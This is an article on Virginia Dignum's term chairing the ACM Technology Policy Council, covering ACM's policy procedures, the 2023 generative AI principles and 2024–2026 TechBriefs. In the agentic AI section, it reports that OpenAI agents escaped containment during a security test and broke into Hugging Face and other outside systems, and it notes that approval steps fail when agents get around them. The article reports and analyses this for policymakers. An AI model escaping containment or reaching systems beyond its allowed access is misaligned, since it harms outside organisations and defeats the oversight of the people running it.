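# Virginia Dignum as chair of the ACM Technology Policy Council

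## The council and Dignum's term as its chair

Virginia Dignum is a computer scientist and professor of responsible artificial intelligence at Umeå University in Sweden, where she leads the AI Policy Lab. She chaired the Technology Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) from 2024 to 2026, first alone and then with a colleague. ACM is an international society of computing researchers and professionals with about 100,000 members. The council sets the agenda for ACM's policy work worldwide and coordinates two regional committees, one for the United States and one for Europe, which write to governments in their regions.

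Dignum studied in Lisbon and Amsterdam and worked in consultancy and system development before returning to research. She received her doctorate in AI from Utrecht University in 2004, taught at Delft University of Technology, and moved to Umeå in 2018. She uses "responsible AI" to mean that people and institutions must answer for how they design, use and govern the technology. TU Wien's short biography *Virginia Dignum* lists her main earlier policy posts, including a seat on the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which wrote ethics guidelines for the European Commission. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed her to his advisory body on the international governance of AI.

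### How ACM organises its policy work

ACM announced the council in September 2019 and placed the two existing regional committees under its guidance. Cherri Pancake, ACM's president at the time, explained that online privacy, data breaches and algorithmic bias cross national borders, and that ACM wanted one place for a global view of them, according to Biometric Update's *ACM launches Technology Policy Council to guide advocacy efforts*.

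Clarkson University's *Clarkson Professor Jeanna Matthews Named to Newly Formed Global Technology Policy Council* (2019) lists the ten members of the first council. Eight were academics, and the other two worked at Google and Intel. Lorraine Kisselburgh of Purdue University chaired it. Jeanna Matthews of Clarkson, who later shared the leadership with Dignum, was also a member. Three of the ten also chaired the committees under the council: the US committee, the Europe committee and the committee for TechBriefs, the council's short reports on single technologies.

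The council has kept that structure. According to Knowledgespeak, a news service for the publishing industry, a policy director on ACM's staff coordinates the association's activities through the council. The regional committees write most of the correspondence with governments. The US committee had around 200 members in mid-2024 and had produced eleven policy texts in the preceding twelve months, more than half of them about AI. The Europe committee had 14 voting members and 166 general members, and it paid a part-time consultant to maintain its contacts with EU policymakers. The two committees mostly work separately. When the G7 governments circulated draft principles for advanced AI in autumn 2023, the Europe committee answered a European Commission survey on 20 October, and the US committee wrote to the State and Commerce departments four days later.

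### How a text becomes a position

The fullest public account of the process is ACM's *US Technology Policy Committee Operating Procedures*, dated 9 January 2025, midway through Dignum's first year. Its rules apply only to the US committee.

The executive committee has five members: the chair, the vice chair, the immediate past chair and two members-at-large. After consulting the wider committee, they start the work by choosing priorities, looking for experts and setting up subcommittees. In 2024 there were eight subcommittees, on subjects from voting to privacy, and Matthews led the one on AI.

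A subcommittee then writes the draft, which may be a statement, a set of principles, a letter or a reply to a government consultation. Any ACM member in good standing may join a subcommittee as a non-voting general member if the committee's chair agrees. The whole US committee reviews the draft and comments on it. The executive committee and ACM's management must both approve the final text, which the US committee then posts on its public list of policy products.

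The procedures set no threshold for that approval. They mention a majority vote only once, for changes to the procedures. Larry Medsker, who then chaired the committee, gives consensus as the aim in *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (Medsker, 2024). The full committee met only about once a quarter, by video, and did most of its business over email lists. Medsker also notes that the positions in everything the committee publishes reflect its own analysis and not necessarily ACM's. This seems slightly at odds with the rule that ACM's management must approve each text, but management probably clears a text for release without adopting its positions.

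The Europe committee has its own procedures, which it shortened in 2023–24. *ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee Activity Report July 2023-June 2024* (Hankin, 2024) describes a similar arrangement: five of the voting members form an executive, and many general members may propose and help write texts but cannot vote.

It is harder to establish how the council itself adopts a text. Its operating procedures, if ACM has published them, are not easy to find. Some texts carry the names of all three bodies, including the June 2023 principles for generative AI (AI systems that produce text, images, sound or code). The US and Europe committees had earlier issued a joint list of seven principles on algorithmic bias. According to ACM's page for the Europe committee, the US committee approved the list first and the Europe committee approved it separately on 25 May. If that practice has continued,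 each regional committee must consent to a joint text, but it remains unclear whether the council then holds its own vote.

### Statements and TechBriefs

A policy statement takes a position, while a TechBrief is a short report by named experts on one technology. ACM describes the primary goal of TechBriefs as "to inform rather than advocate for specific policies". Regional subcommittees draft most policy statements. The TechBriefs Committee recruits outside authors or ACM members for each TechBrief and oversees the text until publication.

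According to the *ACM Technology Policy Council TechBriefs Committee FY 2024 Annual Report* (Shapiro 2024), the committee had eight voting members, decided by consensus and published four issues in the year before Dignum became the council's chair. It gave authors detailed guidance, and a contract editor worked with them from early in the drafting. By June 2024, readers had downloaded TechBriefs more than 61,000 times. Stuart Shapiro, who chaired the committee, described its make-up as older, Western, academic, male and white, and conceded that attempts to make the reports international had mixed success. ACM lists Jody Westby as the committee's chair for 2024–2025, Dignum's first year.

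In practice, TechBriefs do contain recommendations. In *AI Policy Matters*, a newsletter column for ACM's AI specialists, Medsker (2023) summarises one on algorithmic systems, with a call for organisations to build "human-centered safety cultures", and another, then forthcoming, with a call for swift policy action on generative AI. The distinction between informing and advocating is therefore less sharp than the official description suggests. A clearer difference is that a committee takes collective responsibility for its statements, whereas a TechBrief's authors are responsible for its content and the council publishes it.

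ACM describes all its policy work in the same cautious terms. It calls the material it gives policymakers "independent, nonpartisan, and technology-neutral", and Medsker's column goes further with "non-profit, non-lobbying, and entirely apolitical". An older ACM page about the US committee's predecessor comes closest to a definition: an "honest broker" of technical expertise, free from vested interests.

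ACM's committees still take part in political disputes. The US committee called for a moratorium on the use of facial recognition by governments and companies. The Europe committee has proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act that would make providers disclose more about energy and water use. Many people would call that lobbying, a word Medsker does not define. The column describes the mission as helping policymakers and the public to make technically informed decisions. By that description, the committees may argue for a specific rule as long as they argue from technical knowledge and not for a party or commercial client.

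### Who held the chair, and when

The following sequence comes from ACM's public record of the volunteer posts each member has held, and from announcements and annual reports.

| Term | Leadership of the council |
|---|---|
| 2019–2021 | Lorraine Kisselburgh, chair |
| 2021–2024 | James Hendler, chair |
| 2024–2025 | Virginia Dignum, chair; Jeanna Matthews, vice chair |
| 2025–2026 | Virginia Dignum and Jeanna Matthews, co-chairs |

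ACM lists Kisselburgh as chair from 2019 to 2021. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *James Hendler Named Chair of ACM Technology Policy Council* (2021) announced Hendler as the successor on 7 July 2021. Hendler, an AI researcher who helped create the semantic web (a way of labelling web data so machines can process its meaning), had led the US committee since 2018.

Hendler's term appears to have ended in the middle of 2024, though no announcement gives the exact date. Shapiro and Chris Hankin, who chaired the Europe committee, both name Hendler as the council's chair in their annual reports for July 2023 to June 2024. ACM dates Dignum's term as chair from 2024. Since ACM's committees report on years that run from July to June, a change at the start of July 2024 would fit these records. Accounts that date Dignum's term from 2023 do not match them, and could wrongly suggest that she, rather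 than Hendler, was chair when the generative AI principles came out on 27 June 2023.

Medsker's annual report mentions the council's "new Co-Chairs" for the coming year, which began in July 2024. But ACM lists Matthews as co-chair only from 2025. For the year from July 2024, it lists Matthews as vice chair and representative of the special interest groups, ACM's societies for particular branches of computing. Dignum and Matthews may have shared the work from the start and received matching titles later, or Medsker may have used the term loosely.

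The public record does not settle who has led the council since mid-2026. Dignum's entry as co-chair ends in that year. The Europe committee's page lists Dignum and Matthews as the council's co-chairs, but it also lists Yannis Ioannidis as ACM's president. Knowledgespeak's *ACM elects Elisa Bertino as President, announces new leadership team* (2026) gives 1 July 2026 as the start of Bertino's presidency, so the page's list predates July and cannot show whether the co-chairs stayed on.

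### What a chair can decide

The chair's main power is over the agenda. Rensselaer's announcement describes the council as the body that sets the agenda for ACM's global policy work, and Hendler arrived in 2021 with a list of subjects for future papers, including AI and autonomous vehicles. In 2024, Medsker expected the incoming leadership to encourage new policy committees outside the United States and Europe. A chair can press for such things, but other people have to write the papers and staff the committees.

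The council's chair also advises on appointments. Under the 2025 procedures, ACM's president appoints the chair and vice chair of the US committee in odd-numbered years "in consultation with" the council's chair. One round of these appointments fell in 2025, during Dignum's term.

The council's chair also sits on other committees but has few votes on them. The chair is an ex officio member, meaning a member by virtue of the post, of the executive committee that approves US statements. The procedures do not specify whether ex officio members vote there. For the European committee, Hankin's report lists the council's chair among eight ex officio members, separately from the fourteen voting members. Shapiro's roster for the TechBriefs Committee also lists the chair as a non-voting ex officio member, although the council's vice chair had a vote on that committee. These two reports describe Hendler's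 last year, and the arrangements may have changed afterwards.

A chair therefore cannot issue a US statement alone, since the executive committee and ACM's management must both approve it. She also cannot change the US committee's rules, which only its own executive can do. She does not automatically represent ACM in public either. Medsker's report names Westby as ACM's representative for a summit on AI governance that Dignum's own AI Policy Lab was hosting with Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. Nothing in the US procedures makes a speech or article by the council's chair a position of the committee, even if her title appears prominently beside her name.

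## The 2023 principles for generative AI

The council and its two regional committees issued *Principles for the Development, Deployment, and Use of Generative AI Technologies* on 27 June 2023, a year before Dignum succeeded Hendler as chair. Jeanna Matthews wrote it with Ravi Jain and Alejandro Saucedo, according to BigDATAwire's *Regs Needed for High-Risk AI, ACM Says* (2023). Jain chaired the council's working group on generative AI, and Saucedo led the Europe committee's AI subcommittee over the following year.

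There is no sign that Dignum took part in developing the 2023 principles, though she may have commented informally. ACM records no council post for her before 2024, and Hankin does not list her among the Europe committee's voting members for 2023–24. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022), the earlier ACM text on which the 2023 principles build, credits 25 people by name, and she is not one of them.

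The nine principles of 2022 cover legitimacy and competency, minimizing harm, security and privacy, transparency, interpretability and explainability, maintainability, contestability and auditability, accountability and responsibility, and environmental impact. The 2023 text adapts four of them to generative AI, keeps the other five unchanged, and adds four new ones.

The 2022 statement dealt mainly with systems that make or recommend decisions about people, for example in hiring, credit or criminal justice. About six weeks after it was published, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which writes text on request and has no single intended use. The introduction to the 2023 principles, reproduced in *GenAI* (2023), a blog post from ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), refers to "significant or even catastrophic harm" and expresses doubt that existing safeguards will suffice. It also says the principles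 will have to change as the technology does.

### The four new principles

The principle on limits to deployment and use is addressed to lawmakers as well as companies. It recommends new laws to restrict generative AI in certain situations. A high-risk system should operate only with adequate safeguards, including a "human in the loop" who checks what the system does and can overrule it, and only if there is a clear consensus among the relevant stakeholders that the benefits substantially outweigh the harms. *Computer Scientists Release Guidelines for Developing and Using Generative AI*, by the law firm Baker Botts, adds that providers should assess the risks and consider a scale from minimal to unacceptable. Such limits are harder to set for generative AI because the same model can write a birthday poem and answer a question about drug doses.

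The ownership principle is again addressed mainly to lawmakers, who should update intellectual property law to protect human creators without restricting access to permissible data too much. Generative models learn from vast amounts of human work and then produce material that may compete with it. Jain told BigDATAwire that it was unclear who owns the output and whether the provider of the underlying model, the provider of the service, or the creator of the original material is liable for it.

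The US committee soon met this difficulty in ACM's *Response to US Copyright Office Notice of Inquiry* (2023), which cited the ownership principle and shared some of copyright holders' concerns, but warned against a general duty to get permission before training a model on copyrighted work. A company with a commercial chatbot could treat this as a cost of doing business, but academic researchers probably could not afford it, since funders were unlikely to pay for contacting every owner. Both positions fit the principle, which calls for a balance but does not specify one.

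To give people control over their personal data, providers should let them opt out of having it used to train a model. Matthews compared the present situation to a housecleaner who needs access to a home but photographs every closet and piece of paper in it. An opt-out is fairly weak protection, though, because people must first know that a provider holds their data, and the provider may be unable to remove it from a model that has already been trained. In its copyright response, the US committee listed "unlearning" information among the problems researchers still had to solve.

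Correctability means that providers should have a way to track and correct a model's errors. Large language models, which learn to write from large amounts of text, often produce fluent but false statements. Matthews thought they should not be people's main tool for finding information, and blamed part of the problem on advertising that presents them as geniuses. Correcting a model is harder than correcting an encyclopedia, because no single entry contains the mistake, and the model may repeat it when someone words the question differently.

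### The four adapted principles

In 2022, transparency mostly meant documentation. Developers were expected to record how they chose their data and models, and systems were expected to give a confidence level for each output. Under the 2023 version, those who use generative AI should disclose it, particularly where it simulates a human being. Readers and callers often cannot tell whether they are dealing with a person.

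The principle on auditability and contestability is that models, algorithms, data and outputs should be recorded, so that auditors can examine a system and people can challenge what it produced. The earlier statement had a similar list, but with "decisions" instead of "outputs". A generative system may give different answers to the same question, so without a record it can be impossible to establish which answer someone received.

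Baeza-Yates and Matthews had wanted systems to report estimated carbon emissions from both training and use, and to keep those emissions reasonable for the accuracy the task requires. The 2023 principles say generative AI is expected to emit more carbon than older kinds of AI, and they call for reductions where possible. Baker Botts counted this among the less discussed topics in the document.

The last of the eight principles is heightened security and privacy. The 2022 statement recommended good practice at every phase of a system's life. Generative AI adds dangers such as malware in model-written code and "poisoned" training data, which an attacker has altered to change how the model behaves. Those who build and run the systems are mainly responsible for security and privacy.

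### A chatbot for benefit claimants

Suppose a public agency puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about housing benefit. A claimant asks whether she must report two weeks of casual work. The chatbot wrongly answers that she does not have to. Months later, the agency demands repayment and adds a penalty.

Several principles clearly set out what the agency should do. It should have told her she was talking to a machine. It should have kept a record of the exchange and of the model that produced the answer, and she should be able to use that record to contest the penalty. There should be a way to report the error and have it fixed. If the supplier wants to train its models on claimants' conversations, she should be able to refuse.

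The instructions are less definite about how the agency should carry them out. The claimant's conversation may reveal her income, health and family circumstances. An auditor would want the agency to keep the record for years, while a privacy officer would want it deleted early, and the principles set no retention period. They also don't settle whether the agency must find the other claimants who received the same wrong answer. A smaller model would use less energy but might make more mistakes. The 2022 formula helps a little here because it ties acceptable emissions to the accuracy the context requires, and accuracy matters a great deal when people may lose their rent money.

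The largest open question is whether the chatbot counts as high-risk. Baeza-Yates and Matthews had recommended stricter transparency for systems with greater impact, such as those that allocate public resources. A chatbot that only explains the rules does not allocate anything. But Matthews's test was whether users can check the answer themselves. A claimant usually asks because she does not know the rule, so the chatbot is probably high-risk by that test.

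The agency would then need a human in the loop. This could mean an official who approves every answer, which would remove most of the savings, or a telephone number for people who want to speak to someone. The agency would also need a consensus among stakeholders, but the principle does not specify whether claimants must be included or whether one advocacy group could block the project.

Responsibility for the mistake is somewhat clearer. Under one of the five principles carried over from 2022, a public body is accountable for decisions made by the algorithms it uses, and for the whole system as deployed. This suggests that the agency is responsible rather than its supplier, at least as a matter of professional ethics. The 2022 statement expressly left legal liability to lawmakers.

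### The case for regulating high-risk uses

Matthews distinguished using ChatGPT to write a poem, or to polish a text on a subject the writer knows well, from relying on it for facts that the user cannot check. She therefore wanted regulation to concentrate on the systems whose failures would be most severe and most likely, and to make risk management mandatory only for those. She argued that this would leave room for innovation elsewhere. Unlike some other groups, ACM had not called for a pause in AI research, but she described the existing situation in the United States as "a case of the Wild West".

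Her proposal depends on sorting uses in advance, which is difficult for a product that people can use for almost anything. Matthews answered that companies releasing these systems should be much more involved in setting the boundaries and should tell users which purposes are safe. That would help people who misunderstand what a chatbot can do, but it would do less to stop a company or agency that knows the limits and ignores them.

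A more general objection is that broad principles change little without enforcement. ACM cannot fine a company or take a product off the market, and a provider can endorse all eight principles while interpreting "adequate safeguards" to suit itself. The 2022 statement describes its principles as "inspirational" and intended to launch discussion and research, which partly supports the objection.

The best reply is that Matthews and her co-authors never expected voluntary adoption to be enough. Baeza-Yates and Matthews wrote that market forces were unlikely to make companies balance risks to society against their own interests, so public policy was necessary. The 2023 text was meant partly as a framework for policymakers in Washington, and ACM was working with Senator Chuck Schumer's office on possible legislation. On this view, the principles are material for laws and consultations, such as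 the copyright response. This reply explains the purpose of the text well, but none of the evidence shows a legislature adopting a rule because of it.

### Two other texts from 2023

ACM published two further texts on generative AI that autumn. The US committee's statement on detecting AI-generated content dates from 6 October, and ACM announced it on 18 October in *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023). The statement's lead author, Simson Garfinkel, explained that developers could use any working detector to build a generator that evades it. The committee concluded that institutions should generally not reject high-stakes written submissions automatically because a detector has flagged them, even if they offer an appeal. It said automatic rejection of images and other media could be acceptable if humans handled appeals and the risk of false rejections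 was exceedingly low. Under this guidance, the agency in the example above should generally not discard a claimant's letter because software judged that a chatbot had written it.

The other text was a TechBrief by David Leslie and Francesca Rossi on the rapid commercialization of generative AI. insideBIGDATA's *What Does the Commercialization of Generative AI Mean for Society?* (2023) covered it on 2 October. Leslie and Rossi called for an internationally coordinated response and for controls at every stage from design to deployment. They wanted governance to cover the whole supply chain, with obligations proportionate to the risks of each company's products. They also expected the economic gains to be uneven, and Medsker summarised their concern that this could increase inequality and hold back competition.

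### Comparison with the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act was still a draft when the principles appeared, and it became law in 2024. It prohibits a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring, and places extensive duties on a list of high-risk uses. It mainly requires disclosure for chatbots and synthetic media, and it places few obligations on most other systems. General-purpose models have separate rules. The European Commission had proposed the risk tiers in April 2021, so ACM's scale of risk followed the EU's approach, and Matthews openly recommended it as a model for the United States.

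The Act is much more specific about what counts as high-risk. Its list includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A chatbot that only explains the rules would probably fall outside this list, and the agency's main duty would be to tell claimants that they are dealing with a machine. If the agency let the same chatbot assess claims, the high-risk duties would apply, including risk management, logging, human oversight and an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights. The Act treats the example, in which a claimant loses money because of advice, more lightly than Matthews would, because it classifies systems by their intended purpose and she looked at whether the user can catch the error.

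ACM's text is also more demanding in other respects. The Act does not require a consensus that a system's benefits outweigh its harms. It contains no general right to keep personal data out of training, and leaves that matter to data protection law. It does require providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting copyright and to document their models' energy consumption. ACM's Europe committee considers the environmental provisions incomplete because they omit indirect emissions and the energy models use once they are running.

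The Act's advantage over ACM's non-binding principles is that it can be enforced. Companies that breach its high-risk duties risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large firms, although each member state decides how far fines apply to public bodies. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). An agency that uses AI to assess benefit claims must already obey data protection and administrative law, but ACM's principles include safeguards that the Act will not require until December 2027.

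In July 2023 Matthews thought, based on Schumer's remarks, that federal regulation in the United States might be only months away. Since then, binding rules have come largely from the states. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Both laws require large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but they don't regulate a public agency that uses a chatbot to advise benefit claimants.

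## The council's AI reports during Dignum's term

The council published at least seven TechBriefs between July 2024 and June 2026. Three came out in quick succession in 2026 and dealt with decisions governments and companies were then making: whether to buy or build a large language model, how far to rely on AI to write software, and how to control AI systems that act without human approval of each step. Dignum led the council throughout this period, but her name rarely appears in the texts.

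### Buying or building a language model

The brief on buying or building a model appeared in March 2026 alongside a longer white paper, *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu et al., 2026). The white paper addresses governments that want to use language models in public services but find that the leading suppliers are mostly foreign companies. Its authors are Jiahao Lu, Ziwei Xu, William Tjhi, Junnan Li, Antoine Bosselut, Pang Wei Koh and Mohan Kankanhalli. They work at universities and research institutes in Singapore, Switzerland and the United States, and at Salesforce. Some of them led the development of SEA-LION, Singapore's family of models for Southeast Asian languages, or of Apertus, a Swiss public model.

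The quickest option they describe is for a government to rent access to a company's model over the internet and pay for each token (a word or part of a word) it processes. This requires almost no hardware, but the data leaves the government's network, and the supplier can raise its prices or withdraw the service. A government can also pay for a dedicated copy of the model in a cloud it has approved. This gives it more privacy and a stable version of the model, but saves money only if use is heavy.

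Three options combine buying and building. A government can license a commercial model and train it further on its own data. It can leave the model unchanged and connect it to a private database, so that the model answers from documents it retrieves. Singapore's skills agency analyses 30,000 customer cases a quarter this way, reportedly 62.5 times faster than before. Or a government can partner with suppliers, as France and Germany did with Mistral AI and SAP in November 2025, and keep the hardware and data in Europe.

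A government can adapt an open model, whose trained parameters anyone may download, or train a model from scratch, which takes far more computing. The Apertus team used about 6 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) to train a model with 70 billion parameters. Singapore's SEA-LION team adapted a Llama model of the same size with about 76,000 GPU hours, or 1.3% as many, though this excludes the computing Meta had already used to train Llama. The difference helps explain why Singapore switched to adapting open models. The team trained its first models from scratch in 2023, partly because Meta's licence then prohibited commercial use, and switched once better licences were available. It later cut its largest version from 70 billion parameters to 27 billion because users in the region found smaller models cheaper to run.

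### The 19 steps

The framework sets out 19 steps for governments that choose to build, from planning through training and evaluation to deployment and long-term upgrades. The steps are more a list of decisions than a set of instructions, and each decision limits the later ones.

A government planning a model first has to decide what it is for, including which languages it should cover, whether it should handle speech and images, and whether it should carry out tasks as well as answer questions. It then needs staff, data and computing power that match those choices. Lu and colleagues advise governments to copy proven designs instead of attempting new ones. Even a proven design is hard to train. Meta's training run for its largest Llama 3 model was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, nearly eight times a day.

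Evaluation can require almost as much local work as training. The SEA-LION team found no good test sets for Lao or Khmer and had to create its own. Developers must also attack the model to find out whether users can make it produce harmful or unlawful answers. After launch, the government has to serve many users at once, keep logs that auditors can examine, and plan to replace the model. Commercial providers often replace their models within a year, and users may leave a public model that falls behind.

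The paper then lists seven perspectives for governments to use in comparing buying and building: sovereignty, security and privacy, cost, economic development, available resources, national context, and how costs and capabilities are changing. It doesn't weight them, so two governments could give the same answers and still choose differently. Its most useful suggestion is to treat the decision as temporary. A government can buy now, run small training pilots and write its own tests, then reconsider when a supplier changes its terms or open models improve. The pilots keep the option of building open because they give the government experience, which is harder to buy later than hardware.

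### Market concentration and the full cost

A national model is of little value if nobody uses it. Lu and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold 88% of the market for business access to language models. The estimate covers companies that connect their software to a model, so it is weak evidence of which chatbot a member of the public would choose for a question about tax.

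The white paper also measures concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and four equal firms score 2,500. If the three leading companies split their 88% evenly, the index for business access would be about 2,580, and any uneven split would make it higher. For particular uses, the white paper uses 2025 data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to different models. On OpenRouter, a few suppliers dominate translation, programming, legal and health-related tasks.

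They conclude that governments should avoid competing in concentrated fields and focus on services where trust and local knowledge matter most. But law and health fit both descriptions. One of their own reasons for building public models is that a model that assumes American law can give a citizen elsewhere an unlawful answer. The market figures are therefore better at showing how hard it will be to attract users than where a public model is needed.

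DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that training its V3 model took 2.788 million GPU hours and cost $5.576 million, or $2 per GPU hour. These figures cover only the final training run. Lu and colleagues use a multiplier from the research organisation Epoch AI, which puts the total computing used to develop a model at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, because developers also do trial runs and experiments to find the best settings.

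If all of that computing costs $2 an hour, the range is:

- Low estimate: $5.576 million × 1.2 = about $6.7 million
- High estimate: $5.576 million × 4 = about $22.3 million

Both estimates cover only the computing used in development. They exclude salaries, data, safety testing and the cost of running the finished model, so even $22.3 million is too low for the whole project. A team training its first large model might also need more experiments than the multiplier allows for.

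For an overall budget, the paper suggests looking at the market value of companies that have built comparable models, though it acknowledges that these values reflect much more than the model. Market value is a poor basis for a public budget because it includes the profits investors expect.

The paper is weakest on buying. It argues that heavy use can make a subscription more expensive than an internal system, but it never calculates the point at which this happens. All its practical lessons come from people who built models rather than from agencies that bought them. The paper gives a fair reason for this gap, which is that purchase contracts are often confidential.

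One of their examples also seems misplaced. They cite New York City's legal chatbot, which cost more than $600,000 and gave unreliable advice before the city shut it down, as a warning about building models in-house. They suggest that a proprietary model with controlled retrieval may be safer. But the city built its chatbot on Microsoft's Azure AI services, so it was already closer to a hybrid than to an in-house model. The failure probably had more to do with testing than with who owned the model.

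### AI-assisted software development

The April 2026 TechBrief is about "vibe coding". Simson Garfinkel, who led the 2023 statement on AI detectors, wrote it with Mohan Sankaran, Rohan Sharma, Shrinivass Arunachalam Balasubramanian, Arpan Pandey and Aruun Kumar. They define vibe coding as using generative AI to create or modify software.

The main benefit of vibe coding is speed. Someone who cannot program can describe a tool and get a working version, while an experienced developer can try several designs before choosing one. Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) also found in *Vibe Coding in Practice* that it lowers barriers and speeds up prototyping. But many of the people in their review skipped testing, used the code without changing it, or asked the AI to check its own work. An AI that misunderstood the task when it wrote the code may well misunderstand it again when it checks.

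Their evidence comes from "grey literature", material published outside academic journals, such as practitioners' accounts. This is good evidence of how people go wrong but weaker on how often.

Suppose a housing caseworker uses AI to make a small program that calculates rent arrears. It soon saves her weeks of work, but it leaves tenants and a colleague with risks later. The program gives the right totals in normal use, so nobody notices that a hostile user could make it reveal other tenants' records. When the rules change a year later, her colleague has to alter code that neither of them has ever read and that has no tests.

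This suggests that vibe coding is most useful for prototypes and short-lived tools, and most dangerous in systems that hold personal data or must last for years. Lu and colleagues point out that models that write code can also audit it for vulnerabilities, although someone still has to act on the results.

The brief's weakest point is its definition of "vibe coding," which covers both the caseworker, who reads none of the code, and a professional team that reviews and tests every line. Many programmers would use the term only for what the caseworker does. A policymaker who takes the definition literally could impose the same restrictions on both, even though the serious risks come from skipping review and testing.

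### Agentic AI and an incident in July 2026

In June 2026 the council published *Agentic AI*, a TechBrief on systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks. It identifies gaps in liability, security and oversight.

These gaps arise because an agent takes actions itself. A user can ignore a chatbot's bad advice, but an agent may already have sent the payment or deleted the file. The developer, the company that deployed the agent and the user can then each blame the others. An agent also needs access to other systems, which gives an attacker more to exploit. Having a person approve every step loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save, but a person who sees only the result may be too late to prevent a mistake.

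In a report issued on 30 October 2025, ACM's Europe committee had already called existing EU rules insufficient for agentic AI and proposed fundamentally rethinking them, according to AIwire's *ACM* page. There is a reasonable case for this, since an agent can take harmful steps to achieve an intended purpose that keeps it out of the AI Act's high-risk class.

An incident in July 2026 is a useful check on the three gaps. GMU CARE's *Agentic AI* (2026), a George Mason University brief for policymakers in Virginia, describes how a large group of OpenAI agents escaped from their containment environment during a security test on 21 July. They reached the internet and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and other outside systems.

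The incident is strong evidence of a security gap, because the agents were supposed to be confined and their escape also exposed other organisations' systems. It does not show how often a commercial agent would do the same, since a security test may differ greatly from ordinary use.

The incident also supports the concern about oversight. Nobody stopped the agents before they broke into other systems, even though this was a security test. A large group of agents can take more steps at once than one person could check.

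Lu and colleagues recommend strict human approval and audit records for agents in government. But an approval step helps only if agents cannot get around it, and these agents had already escaped containment. An audit record would have helped mainly afterwards.

The incident is a weaker test of the liability gap than of the others. The break-ins affected outside systems, so someone may have to pay for any damage, and a court might well look first to whoever ran the agents. Liability would be harder to assign in ordinary commerce, where a customer may use one company's agent built on another company's model.

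To show that the incident was not isolated, GMU CARE states that 82% of US companies report unexpected behaviour by agents. The figure is less informative than it looks, because it presumably covers only firms that already use agents, and "unexpected" could mean anything from a badly named file to a break-in.

### Privacy, digital government and energy

The other TechBriefs of the period are less directly about AI. The one on data privacy came out on 25 July 2024, at the start of Dignum's term, so most of the work on it must have taken place under Hendler. Its co-author Micah Altman, of MIT, told ACM (2024) that generative AI and other new technologies had made old approaches to privacy obsolete. One such approach is to publish only totals and averages. If an employer publishes its total payroll before and after one person leaves, anyone can subtract the second figure from the first and learn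 that person's salary. The brief therefore calls for laws that account for cumulative risk across many data releases, and for wider use of privacy-enhancing technologies.

A TechBrief on accessibility followed sometime before October 2025. On 23 October, ACM (2025) announced another on government digital transformation, which urges governments to finish moving their services online with safeguards, and in particular with transparency and accountability for AI. The brief on automatic speech recognition, software that turns speech into text, came out in December.

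The Europe committee focused on environmental impact in 2025. According to ACM, it sent the European Commission five recommendations on data centres. Its main complaint was that EU law lacks binding efficiency targets and full reporting duties. It wanted enforceable standards for energy and water, coverage of more facilities, and long-term planning for the demand that AI creates. In its second paper, the committee proposed amendments to the AI Act on energy and water, which were also meant to let the public see and compare AI systems' climate data.

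Figures in the buy-or-build paper support the committee's demand for data on the energy that models use after training. Lu and colleagues cite estimates of 24.69 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent for training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, and 1.14 grams for a 400-token answer from Mistral's Large 2, the latter estimate being Mistral's own. About 22 million such answers would match the emissions from training BLOOM, and a popular national service could reach that number quickly. The comparison is rough because the estimates concern different models and probably count different things. Still, a rule that covered only training could miss most of a widely used system's emissions.

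### Dignum's part in the texts

| Text | Date | Dignum's part |
|---|---|---|
| Data privacy | July 2024 | ACM's release quotes Altman and Shapiro, not her |
| Europe committee's two environmental papers | 2025 | Member of the committee by virtue of her council post; no sign that she wrote them |
| Government digital transformation | October 2025 | ACM's notice does not mention her |
| Europe committee's report on agentic AI | October 2025 | Unclear |
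| Speech recognition | December 2025 | Unclear |
| Buying or building a language model | March 2026 | Not an author; ACM's release does not name her |
| AI-assisted software development | April 2026 | Not an author |
| Agentic AI | June 2026 | Unclear |

The buy-or-build paper has the closest documented connection to Dignum. The paper thanks the members of the council for reviewing it, without naming them, and she may have been one of the reviewers. Kankanhalli, the corresponding author, was also on the council. ACM (2025) reported in its summer newsletter that he gave the keynote at an ACM event on AI and development finance in Seville, where Dignum and ACM's president moderated the panel. The two had therefore worked together on AI policy some months before the paper appeared, so it is plausible that she encouraged the project, but there is no direct evidence that she proposed it or shaped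 its conclusions.

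## What Dignum argued in public while she led the council

During and shortly after her documented term, Dignum expressed her own opinions in a book, regular blog posts, talks and interviews. She spoke for ACM in only a few of these. Her influence on the council's texts is hard to trace.

### The roles in which she spoke

The clearest case of her speaking for ACM is a session at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 20 February 2026. She hosted it with Matthews and introduced them both as chairs of the council, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *From Technical Safety to Societal Impact* (2026). The speakers included ACM's president, Yannis Ioannidis, and its policy director, Tom Romanoff. The session adopted no text, though Dignum hoped to combine the contributions into a report or a list of requests. Eight days later she published "The Optics of Inclusion", an essay about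 the summit, under her own name on her blog, *Thinking in Public*.

She also worked for other bodies. Lourino Chemane, who leads the drafting of Mozambique's national AI strategy, told the Delhi session that UNESCO was supporting the work and that Dignum was the team's leading expert.

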